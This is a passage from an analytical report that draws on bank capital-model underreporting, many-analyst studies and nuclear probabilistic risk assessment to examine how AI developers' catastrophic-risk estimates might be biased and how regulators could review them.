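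Someone in the banks seems to have known that the loans under the risk models were riskier than the banks reported to their supervisor, because the banks charged more interest on them. Rates averaged 8.8% on these loans and 7.9% on the rest, and the gap remained when the researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year. The researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

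The shortfall was greatest among the borrowers that banks rated safest:

| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 lent, using reported rates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

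If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital for these loans, 76% more than they held. The safest-rated group accounts for 24.4 billion of that.

Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because the group with the lowest estimates will contain many loans whose risk banks happened to underestimate. But honest errors alone would also make the average estimate in the highest group too high, because that group will contain many loans whose risk banks overestimated. Instead, the average estimate in that group was below the actual default rate.

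Under the formula, banks also gain the most from lowering their estimates for safe borrowers. In a draft of the same paper, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) calculated that going from 1% to 0.5% saves about 2.4 euros of capital per 100 lent, while going from 3% to 2.5% saves about 0.6. Other comparisons also link underreporting to how much a bank stood to gain. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates for the same company than well-capitalized banks did, and so did banks that earned most of their income from lending. Size fit this pattern less well, since the larger of the 45 banks underreported less.

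#### How the estimates came to be too low

The banks don't appear to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new rules. But among loans under the risk models, those made in the year after the reform had a larger shortfall than those made in the year before, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010.

One explanation is that loan officers stopped recording bad news that only they knew, such as doubts about a company's managers. Another doesn't require dishonesty. If several banks' risk models make random errors about a company, the bank with the most optimistic model can offer the best terms and tends to win the loan. It therefore accumulates loans whose risk it has underestimated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but think the higher interest rates are evidence that it isn't the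 full explanation. Either way, the banks ended up with too little capital, and a supervisor looking for altered numbers would have found none.

Supervisors were also handicapped by having hundreds of risk models to check. They assessed the models one at a time, which gave them far less data than the researchers had, and they did not see the interest rates.

The central result, that banks reported too little risk, is in every version of the paper, but the figures and other claims changed. The 2015 draft put the gap between estimates for the same company at 22% to 45% and claimed that the reform had increased banks' credit risk. In a working paper released through the European Central Bank, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) emphasized that internal estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates and that loan losses were higher. The abstract of Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022),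 published in the *Journal of Finance*, gives no such figure. It emphasizes that banks with more to gain underreported more, and makes the narrower claim that the rules affected banks' ability to absorb shocks.

### Shared loans, trading losses and an official review

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared these estimates from 15 banks for 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with lower capital ratios gave lower estimates, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in the ratio. Across loan portfolios, the gap between banks reached one percentage point, which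 could raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

Plosser and Santos found that banks with lower capital ratios gave lower risk estimates. Arithmetic alone would produce the opposite pattern, because a low estimate raises a bank's reported capital ratio. The pattern also held within individual banks over time, so it can't be explained simply by bolder banks holding less capital and worrying less about risk. It was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos 2018), reaches the same conclusion. Neither version shows that the estimates were too low, because both compare them with other banks' estimates rather than with defaults.

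The American and German studies disagree about where the bias is largest. Plosser and Santos found that weakly capitalized banks lowered their estimates most for risky borrowers. They attributed this to the Basel formula, under which a bank must cut a high estimate further to save the same capital. Behn and colleagues found the largest bias for safe borrowers and used the same formula to explain it. The results may differ partly because the studies measured bias differently, but a theory that can explain both results gets little support from either. The link between bias and scarce capital is firmer, since both studies found it. However, Federal Reserve Board research on nine banks found that although their default estimates for shared loans differed substantially, only a few banks were consistently above or consistently below the median.

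Banks' risk estimates can be checked sooner for trading than for lending. A bank reports its "value at risk", a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, so if the estimate is accurate, the bank should exceed it less than once a quarter on average. In a first draft of *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2014) found that when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had three times as many of these breaches in the next quarter. Market turmoil could cause both the fall in capital and the breaches, so they added a test in the published version (2017) at a point where the Basel rules abruptly change the benefit of underreporting. The result again supports the explanation that banks underreport because they benefit from it. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under strain, which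 is when regulators most need accurate figures.

Banks can lower their reported value at risk through choices that look technical. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines the published details of 17 large banks' risk models from 2002 to 2019. Using more than the required year of past data raised reported risk by 50%, and using Monte Carlo simulation instead of replaying past market movements raised it by 10%. Banks with little equity were less likely to do either. Outside turbulent periods, the choices that gave lower figures did not lead to frequent breaches, so banks could make them without attracting penalties. The same kind of analytic flexibility reduced the cybercrime estimate by a factor of 60, but the bank study also provides evidence of which firms use it.

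In 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB) began the Targeted Review of Internal Models, a large inspection of banks' risk models. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings for banks to correct. The corrections added about 275 billion euros to the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based. This was a 12% increase for the models the ECB investigated. With a capital requirement of 8%, it represents about 22 billion euros of capital. The banks' main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points on average, according to Risk.net's *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks*. The review found that banks had underestimated their risks, but it did not test why. Innocent mistakes should go in both directions, so such a large net increase is suspicious. However, inspectors whose job is to prevent bank failures will also look harder for underestimates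 of risk than for overestimates.

### Evidence that banks are cautious

Other evidence is more favorable to banks. Global Credit Data's *PD Benchmarking Report 2019* (2019) pooled corporate loan records from 26 large financial institutions and found that the default estimates these institutions used for regulation were typically higher than actual default rates. Global Credit Data is a group of banks, so it has an interest in this result. But *Banks' credit loss forecasts* (2023), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, also found a large precautionary element in capital requirements. It compared the expected and actual credit losses of 65 large banks from 2009 to 2022. Banks that expected higher losses generally had them, but the estimates were poor at predicting how losses would change over time, and more profitable banks tended to be too optimistic.

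The periods covered explain part of the conflict. Basel estimates are meant to reflect both good and bad years, so they should exceed actual losses in good years, and much of the 2010s was good for borrowers. Supervisors also tightened their checks after the financial crisis. But the two sets of results also measure different things. If honest analysis plus a required safety margin would give a default rate of 3%, but a bank reports 2.5% because of the incentive, the bank still looks cautious when only 2% of borrowers default. Comparing total estimates with losses would miss this reduction of half a percentage point, which the German and American comparisons between banks can detect.

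### What the regulator cannot see

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, sets out the problem mathematically. Several risk models are plausible, and the bank knows which one is right, but the regulator sees only the one the bank reports. Colliard calls this a "hidden model" problem and distinguishes it from an honest mistake about which model is right, which needs a different remedy. An honest mistake should not depend on what the bank stands to gain, so if banks turn to more optimistic models when demand for loans rises or capital rules tighten, they are choosing models strategically.

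In theory, a regulator can get banks to report honestly by penalizing any bank whose losses would have been unlikely under the risk model it reported. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) finds that actual penalties are too weak to do this. Rare disasters are a deeper problem, because two risk models may predict the same ordinary losses and differ only on extreme ones. Nothing then reveals that a bank chose the optimistic model until the disaster comes, by which time the bank has failed and can't pay a penalty. Colliard's alternatives are to reward banks for cautious reports or to make capital requirements depend less on what banks report. The same problem applies to AI, since a developer's favorable risk model and a more pessimistic one may predict the same everyday misuse and differ only on catastrophes, which could cause far more damage than the developer could pay for.

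The regulator could instead audit the bank to find out what it knows, but audits cost money and the auditor may have mixed motives. Mariathasan and colleagues note, citing Colliard's later work, that a national supervisor that ignores harm to other countries is more likely to approve a biased risk model. The harm from an AI catastrophe could also cross borders, while the jobs and tax revenue from a developer stay mostly in its home country.

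Audits can also discourage banks from studying their own risks. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2019) consider a bank that can develop more than one risk model and choose which to show the regulator. The regulator can discover the others by monitoring the bank, but a bank that expects this will develop fewer of them. In an invented example, a bank could spend 1 million euros on a second study of its loans, which would help it lend more wisely, a benefit worth half a million. The study is equally likely to show less risk than the bank's current estimate, saving 3 million in capital costs, or more risk, adding 3 million if the regulator finds out. On average, the bank would gain 1 million from the study if it could hide a bad result, but lose half a million if the regulator were certain to find it.

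- If the bank can hide a bad result, it expects to gain 1.5 million from lower capital costs and half a million from better lending. After paying for the study it is 1 million ahead, so it goes ahead.
- If the regulator sees everything, the possible saving and the possible extra cost cancel out. The bank would pay 1 million for half a million of better lending, so it doesn't run the study, and nobody learns the result.

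Leitner and Yilmaz conclude that a regulator should monitor closely when the bank's private gain from more information is either high or low enough, and may do better to monitor less otherwise. When the gain is high enough, the bank will run the study despite heavy monitoring, and when it is low enough, the bank would not have run the study anyway. Between these extremes, heavy monitoring can deter the bank from running it.

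AI developers have strong reasons to measure what their models can do, since they sell those abilities, but less commercial reason to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Close inspection of capability tests therefore probably won't discourage developers from running them. But if a regulator demands every internal estimate of catastrophic risk, developers may stop making them, as NASA did during Apollo to avoid alarming the public. The regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to make these estimates, so that they can't avoid a bad result by leaving the risk uncalculated.

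### How far the comparison carries over to AI

German banks were able to report estimates well below actual defaults for five years, even with thousands of defaults on record. An AI developer could underestimate its risk for much longer, because it would have few or no catastrophes to compare with its estimate. A bank with 10,000 loans that predicts a 1.8% default rate expects 180 defaults a year. If 250 borrowers default, bad luck is an unlikely explanation unless a recession has hit many of them at once. But if an AI developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year when it is really 5%, the developer still has a 60% chance of going ten years without one, and those ten years would seem to confirm its estimate.

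AI developers are rewarded less directly for low estimates, though, because no law converts their estimates into costs by formula, as the Basel rules do for banks. A high estimate matters mainly when it crosses a threshold that obliges the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. A developer far below the threshold gains little by lowering its estimate further, so any bias should be greatest near the threshold.

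AI developers also have reasons to avoid low estimates, but these are weaker than they appear. A company that promises safety will look foolish if it calls a risk negligible shortly before an accident, and California can fine it for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, fear of liability can also make estimates lower or vaguer, because a high number in writing could later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. Dramatic warnings attract the press and investors, because a dangerous AI model sounds like a powerful one. These warnings usually concern future AI or the whole industry, though, and a developer can issue them while rating its current product as safe. Banks also had a strong motive for accuracy, since they lose their own money on bad loans, but that motive seems to have affected the interest rates they charged more than the estimates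 they reported.

Evidence of underreporting by AI developers would have to show estimates changing with the developer's gain when the risk has not changed. Several patterns would count:

- Estimates bunch just below the level that triggers expensive safeguards, or developers redefine that level mainly when a new AI model is about to reach it.
- Developers give lower estimates when a rival has just released a competing product or when they are short of money, as banks did when short of capital.
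- A developer rates its own AI model as safer than outside analysts do, but agrees with them about its competitors' models.
- Published estimates are lower than the forecasts that the company uses internally, for example when it buys insurance or decides which staff may use an AI model.

No evidence comparable to the bank studies shows whether AI developers underestimate risk when low estimates benefit them, and developers have published too few numerical estimates to test this properly. Anthropic's record is mixed. Its rewritten threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is what a company avoiding a high rating would produce, but it might also be an honest improvement. Anthropic also disclosed the gap in its weapons filter and raised its own risk grades for known weapons and for misalignment. A company interested only in low estimates would not have done that, but one that wanted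 to seem careful might have.

Behn and colleagues could detect the bias in Germany because the same banks had also made estimates that did not affect their capital. AI regulators could still create a similar comparison by collecting numerical estimates before high ones have any adverse consequences for developers, then asking for new estimates of the same models after those consequences take effect. If the estimates fell and the developer could point to no new evidence or safeguard, the size of the drop would measure the incentive's effect.

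## How far honest analysts differ on the same question

A developer's risk estimate can be lower than an outsider's even if nobody has slanted it, because careful analysts with nothing to gain also disagree. A regulator needs to know how much such analysts differ before it treats a low estimate as a sign of bias.

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) separates the honest use of analytic flexibility from its abuse by the reason for each choice. Analysts abuse that flexibility when they pick a method because it gives the desired answer rather than because it seems best, even if the method is easy to defend and they don't notice their motive. The finished report looks the same whichever reason led to the choice. Deceit is easier to define, because inventing a test result or concealing a bad one is never a defensible choice.

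### Many teams, one data set

To measure how much honest analysts disagree, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams answered with odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest-skinned. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

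The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, such as a player's position or height, and many different statistical methods. The most extreme estimates somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The highest was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and the middle 15 teams' estimates all fell between 1.21 and 1.39. Still, a reader who saw only one team's paper would have had a 31% chance of seeing one that found no significant effect.

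Expertise did not explain the spread, since the nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials disagreed about as much as the others. The quality of the work, as far as other analysts could judge it, did not explain it either. Teams with higher ratings had a median estimate of 1.31, and those with lower ratings had a median of 1.28. The teams had also commented on one another's methods before submitting their final figures.

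*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which 70 teams used the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. All but one of the teams had published research using this type of scan. No two teams analyzed the data in the same way. They largely agreed on four hypotheses, but on each of the other five, between 21% and 37% of teams found an effect.

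Some of the disagreement arose because several teams had set up their statistical models incorrectly. But teams with very similar maps of brain activity also gave opposite answers, and when the researchers pooled the maps, they found considerable consensus. A yes-or-no question can make a small difference look like a contradiction. If a regulator asks only whether a risk is above a limit of 100 million dollars, estimates of 90 and 110 million will lead to opposite answers.

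In the largest of these experiments, *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams the same 720 million trading records for a European stock-index future and asked about six trends, including whether the market had become more efficient, meaning roughly that its price movements had become harder to predict. The median answer was that efficiency had declined by 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the teams' estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points, compared with the span of about 3.4 points that chance variation in the data would typically produce. One team reported an increase of 74,491% a year. Teams disagreed less on questions that left them fewer decisions, such as how clients' share of trading had changed.

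Teams in this study received comments from two anonymous reviewers, then saw the five highest-rated papers, and could revise their answers after each step. This feedback narrowed the range of the middle half of answers by 47%. Academic standing made little difference, though teams with stronger credentials gave fewer extreme answers. Answers varied less among teams whose results outsiders could reproduce and among teams that reviewers rated highly. The link with reviewer ratings is less certain, because an earlier version of the study, Menkveld, Schertler and Theissen (2021), used different statistics and found it to be weak.

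The teams' convergence doesn't show that their estimates were accurate, because in the final round they could adopt a figure from one of the papers they had seen, and nobody knows the true trend. The teams also mostly underestimated how much they would disagree, so an analyst's own sense of how controversial a result is may not help a regulator much.

Some evidence on expertise is more positive. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a later comparison of 38 analyses of brain activity measured with near-infrared light, did link results to experience. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one of the data sets. But a regulator can't assume that hiring better-qualified analysts will eliminate disagreement.

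### Several teams, one plant

Estimating the risk of an industrial plant is closer to what AI developers do, because analysts must estimate the frequency of accidents that have rarely or never happened. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, began asking several teams to analyze the same problem. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four of these exercises, which covered system reliability, failures with a shared cause, human error and whole sequences of events. In the exercise on shared causes, ten teams analyzed the backup water supply of the Grohnde nuclear reactor in Germany. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error.

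In an early exercise on system reliability, each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation in a developer's report can mislead in the same way. It shows how uncertain the answer is if the team made the right choices about scenarios, data and structure, but another team might have chosen differently.

The Joint Research Centre and the Danish laboratory Risø later coordinated ASSURANCE, in which seven teams assessed the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. The teams received the same documents, could visit the site once and agreed on a set of common assumptions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams still differed greatly on how often the same accidents would happen and how much harm would follow.

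Lauridsen and colleagues attribute part of such variation to gaps in knowledge and part to what they call operational uncertainty, which comes from the analysts' own choices:

- which database of equipment failures to use, and which figure to take from it
- how to break the plant down into parts
- which physical model to use for the escaping gas, and how to use it (analysts running the same computer code can get significantly different results)
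- which accidents to leave out for lack of time
- which methods and values the national regulator expects

The teams that worked with probabilities agreed well on the ranking of the accidents, even though their frequency estimates were far apart. Seven developers or consultants might likewise disagree about the chance of an AI-enabled attack but agree that one type of attack is more likely than another. The ranking would help a regulator decide what to work on first, but it wouldn't help much with a legal limit on the total risk. Even the ranking depended on the type of analysis, since teams that used a deterministic approach, without probabilities, could reach completely different conclusions about which accidents mattered.

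Analysts probably disagree more about AI. Plant analysts have failure records for tanks and valves, while AI analysts often have only expert judgment. The organizers of ASSURANCE also reduced the spread of estimates by assuming that more people lived near the plant than did. Otherwise much of the risk would have fallen on people far away, where gas concentrations and their effects on health are harder to predict.

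### What happens when someone picks the lowest answer

If honest estimates vary this much, a developer can get a low one without altering any figures. Suppose defensible estimates of a risk follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. About two-thirds of them are within a factor of three of the middle value. This spread is an assumption, but a plausible one, since two readers can differ by a factor of ten over the meaning of "very unlikely".

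The lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the median. Here that is 0.77 of a power of ten, or a factor of about six, so a developer that tries ten versions and reports the lowest will typically report about a sixth of the median value.

| Versions tried | Typical lowest estimate, as a share of the middle value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.38 |
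| 10 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

Ten versions is not many, because four yes-or-no choices produce 16. Versions from one team will share many assumptions, though, so they will vary less and the effect will be smaller. Selection can also happen without anyone running ten versions. A developer might ask three consultants for a preliminary view and hire the one who seems most sensible, who may be the one with the lowest figure.

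A regulator would find this hard to prove from the number alone, because about 6% of honest analysts would get a sixth of the middle value or less at their first attempt. Smaller biases are even harder to detect. A bias of 25%, about the size found among the German banks, is only a quarter of a standard deviation here. Even a regulator that knew the middle value would need about 125 independent estimates to have an 80% chance of detecting that bias with a standard statistical test. The bank researchers had thousands of loans, but an AI regulator may have a few dozen reports a year, so it will have to look at how developers reached their estimates.

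### Steps that succeed together

An analyst's decision whether to treat the steps of an attack as independent can outweigh all their other choices. Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers have, on average, a 10% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, 1 attacker in 100,000 completes all five. If the same tenth of attackers succeed at every step, 1 in 10 does. The two results differ by a factor of 10,000, although the average chance of success at each step is the same.

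Neither extreme is realistic, but even moderate dependence can make the estimate far too low. If a tenth of attackers have a 46% chance at each step and the rest have 6%, the average is still 10%, but about 1 attacker in 500 completes the attack, 200 times as many as if the steps were independent. The error grows quickly with the number of steps. In the earlier cybercrime example, which had only two stages, ignoring differences in skill made the estimate too low by less than half.

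Nuclear engineers call this problem common cause failure. A reactor may have three backup pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the pumps failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But the University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists causes that can disable several identical components at once, including vibration, contaminants and bad maintenance. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 1,000. An AI developer with three safeguards faces the same problem, because a trick that gets past a filter may also get past a monitor, especially if both are AI models trained on similar data.

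Analysts can also overcorrect. One participant in the Ispra exercise warned in *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986) that errors in applying data from one system to another with a different number of backups lead to extremely pessimistic results.

Uncertain parameters can also be related. In the first section's example, the success rate at the hard step (2%, 5% or 8%) and the cost of an attack ($100 million, $500 million or $900 million) were independent, and expected harm averaged $500 million a year. If a high success rate always goes with a high cost, perhaps because a more capable AI model increases both, only three combinations remain, with expected harms of $40 million, $500 million and $1.44 billion a year. The average rises to $660 million, and the chance of the worst result rises from one in nine to one in three.

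A risk model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But including these dependences requires further estimates, which may be so uncertain that the analyst gains nothing. A reviewer can still ask for the result under both independence and strong dependence. If the AI model is acceptable in both cases, the dependence between each pair doesn't need to be estimated.

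### Finding out which inputs matter

A reviewer who can't establish the right value of a parameter can still find out whether it matters. The simplest way is to change one input at a time and leave the rest at their middle values. In the same example, changing the success rate alone gives results from 200 to 800 million dollars, and changing the cost alone gives 100 to 900 million. This method understates the full range because it never changes both inputs together. The result is 40 million if both are low and 1.44 billion if both are high.

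Changing one input at a time fails worse when one safeguard backs up another. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and human reviewers miss 1% of those, so that 1 in 10,000 gets through. Switching off either safeguard raises this to 1 in 100, which may look tolerable, but switching off both lets everything through. An analyst who changes only one input at a time will never see that case. The case is realistic, because a single setting had turned off both blocking and logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

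Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, over their whole ranges, and calculates how much each contributes to the spread of the results (measured as variance). Here the cost of an attack alone accounts for about 55% of the spread and the success rate alone for 31%. The other 13% comes from their interaction, the extra effect of both being high or low together. A related method, based on Shapley values, splits the interaction's share between the two inputs, giving 62% to cost and 38% to the success rate. The reviewer now knows to spend more time on the cost.

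Jackson and colleagues suggest such methods as a partial substitute for checking estimates against real catastrophes. If the parameters' order of importance stays much the same when different experts supply the inputs, the risk model is at least coherent, though it may still be wrong. A developer can also influence the result by choosing the ranges. Narrowing the success rate from 2–8% to 4–6% cuts that parameter's own share of the spread from 31% to about 6%, and the reviewer may stop asking about it.

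### Running every defensible combination

Multiverse analysis varies the structure of the calculation as well as the numbers. The analyst lists the defensible options at every decision, runs every combination and reports all the results. Silberzahn and colleagues recommend it to researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also propose it, preferably done by more than one team.

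The eight combinations of baseline, safeguards and scenarios in the second section form a small multiverse. From lowest to highest, they give 5, 10, 25, 30, 50, 60, 150 and 300 million dollars a year. Anyone who saw the full list would know that 5 million was the lowest result and that the median was about 40 million.

The full set of results also shows which decisions matter. Menkveld and colleagues ran a multiverse analysis on the financial data and found that the results depended heavily on the time scale. Analysts who compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find that the market had become less efficient, while some who compared days and months found the opposite. Knowing this, people can debate which time scale is right instead of whose answer to believe.

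The fact that six of the eight estimates are below a limit of 100 million dollars doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the risk is below it, because the proportion depends on which options someone put on the list. A developer could add ten slightly different safeguard tests, all favorable, and most of the results would then be low. A regulator should therefore pay more attention to the range, and to the choices that produce its upper end, than to the number of results on each side of a limit.

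#### Who decides what is defensible

*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that a multiverse analysis treats every option on the list as correct, so the remaining disagreement is about which options belong there. In the cybercrime example, a reviewer could object that leaving out a known scenario is never defensible in an estimate of total risk. If the regulator agrees, the estimates of 10, 50, 60 and 300 million dollars remain. If the regulator also requires a baseline without AI, only 60 and 300 million remain.

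The developer should not have the final say over which options are on the list, because it benefits if they all give low risk estimates. But a regulator acting alone could include so many remote possibilities that no AI model would ever pass, or so few options that only its preferred answer remained. Outside specialists could decide instead, though the football experiment gives some reason for caution. Expert ratings of the analyses in that experiment had almost no relation to their results, so removing the low-rated ones would have left much of the disagreement in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI also lacks a stable scientific consensus for reviewers to appeal to.

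Specialists can still remove mistaken options. The teams analyzing the football data argued over whether to adjust for a player's club and league, since the data gave only the current club while the red cards came from a whole career. The organizers asked the ten teams that had made these adjustments to rerun their analyses without them, and then let each team choose its final version. A regulator could adopt most of that procedure. Either the regulator or the developer could propose an option, the developer would run it, and anyone who wanted to exclude it would have to give a reason that didn't depend on the result. Fixing the list of options before anyone had seen the results would help, though Silberzahn and colleagues point out that committing to a plan in advance would not have made their 29 teams agree.

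### Several risk models, and simpler ones

Participants in the AI workshop described by Jackson and colleagues largely agreed that the field will need several risk models instead of one. If models with different assumptions give similar estimates, those estimates are more credible. If the estimates differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter most. Different models may also show the same safeguard working best while giving different estimates of the total damage, much as the ammonia teams agreed on the ranking of accidents. Similar results are weaker evidence if the models share data or experts, or if they all routinely assume independence.

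Combining analysts' estimates into one number requires another choice, which can change the result. Suppose three equally credible risk models put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The ordinary average is 0.37%, while the geometric mean, which averages the powers of ten, is 0.1%. The ordinary average is correct if each risk model is equally likely to be right, but a developer might find the geometric mean more natural. Weather forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so a regulator should see the separate estimates as well as any average.

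There is a good argument for keeping each risk model simple. The financial teams agreed more when they had fewer decisions to make, and a reviewer can check five parameters more thoroughly than fifty. Workshop participants also doubted that the available data justify very detailed risk models, which can look precise while depending heavily on guesses.

A simpler model still requires judgments about how the steps of an attack depend on each other. If a risk model replaced all five steps with a single "chance of success", a reviewer would have no dependences to question, and nobody else could tell whether the expert who supplied the number had considered them. A better compromise is often to keep the steps and link them to one shared cause, as the Bayesian network in the first section did with the attacker's skill. Linking ten parameters to skill takes ten estimates, instead of the 45 needed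 to link every pair, and a cybersecurity expert could try to estimate how much better skilled attackers are at each step.

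## Peer review of risk models in nuclear safety

An expert's guess about how much better skilled attackers do at each step is easier to trust if other experts have looked for faults in it. In peer review, outside specialists examine the developer's risk model without building a second one. US nuclear regulators made peer review central to their procedure after they published a risk study with far too little checking.

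### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of whole power plants. It began in 1972 under the Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, and Saul Levine, from the agency's staff, directed the work. Some of the agency's officials wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by Tom Wellock of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At the start, an official named Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

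The NRC took over the regulation of reactors in January 1975 and published the finished study that October. In its press release, it gave a one-in-five-billion yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant. Critics attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially about the summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member panel, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. The members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety and spent a year on the review.

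The panel's verdict was mixed. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the method of fault trees and event trees was sound, and they urged the NRC to use it more. They also credited the study with showing that small leaks and human errors contribute a lot to the risk. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

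The panel had much less faith in the numbers. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. The study underestimated operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which raised the estimate, but it probably also underestimated failures with a shared cause, which lowered it. They were certain the error range was too narrow. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

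One of the errors concerned a fire in 1975 at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. Seven of a reactor's eleven pressure-relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. Rasmussen's team calculated the chance that the last four would have failed sooner, when the reactor was boiling off its cooling water faster. The team assumed the valves could fail at random at any moment and took five and a half hours as their average time to failure, which gives a 63% chance of an earlier failure. But the four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they stopped because frequent use had emptied it. Lewis and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on a tank of gas has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

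Reviewers had to know how the valves worked to catch that mistake, but they could catch others with arithmetic alone. The team wrote that if radioactive strontium leaked into a fairly small river, its concentration would stay well below the permitted level. When the panel redid the calculation with the study's own figures, the concentration was ten times the limit for drinking water. The team also defended fault trees by citing 50 cases in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of four of the prediction. But these cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part with a known record, so they were weak evidence about a whole reactor.

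Few outsiders could have found such errors, because the report was so hard to follow. It was nearly a foot thick, with no index or continuous page numbers, and tracing one calculation meant going from the main report to one appendix and then another. Lewis and colleagues called it "inscrutable" and said this had crippled many attempts at peer review. Reviewers of the draft also had too little time, and Rasmussen's team often answered them defensively. One company told the panel that it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final version.

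Most politicians and members of the public read only the executive summary, which the panel found misleading. The summary compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from car crashes and hurricanes, but counted only people who would die soon after the accident, not those who would die later from cancer. Several reviewers had asked the team to at least label the figures "early fatalities", but it had not.

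The NRC accepted the panel's findings in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on January 18, 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. It told staff to send the panel's report to all known recipients of the study and to attach the criticism to any future copies. But it kept the method, and staff could still use the study to compare designs or rank accidents by importance, as long as they took the criticisms into account.

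Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators, both of which the study had named as important sources of risk. The accident revived interest in PRA. The study had been more useful for ranking dangers than for measuring the total risk, much like the estimates for the ammonia store.

The electricity companies' research institute, EPRI, also reviewed the study. The Science Applications, Inc. report *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figures were most likely 12 times too high and could not be as much as four times too low. It agreed with Lewis that the error range was too narrow, and estimated that it was too narrow by a factor of 13. The later record does not support a twelvefold overestimate, at least for core melts, which Benjamin and colleagues found to be more frequent than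 the study had predicted. Two reviews by competent people therefore agreed that the study understated its uncertainty but disagreed about the direction of its error.

### How the procedure works today

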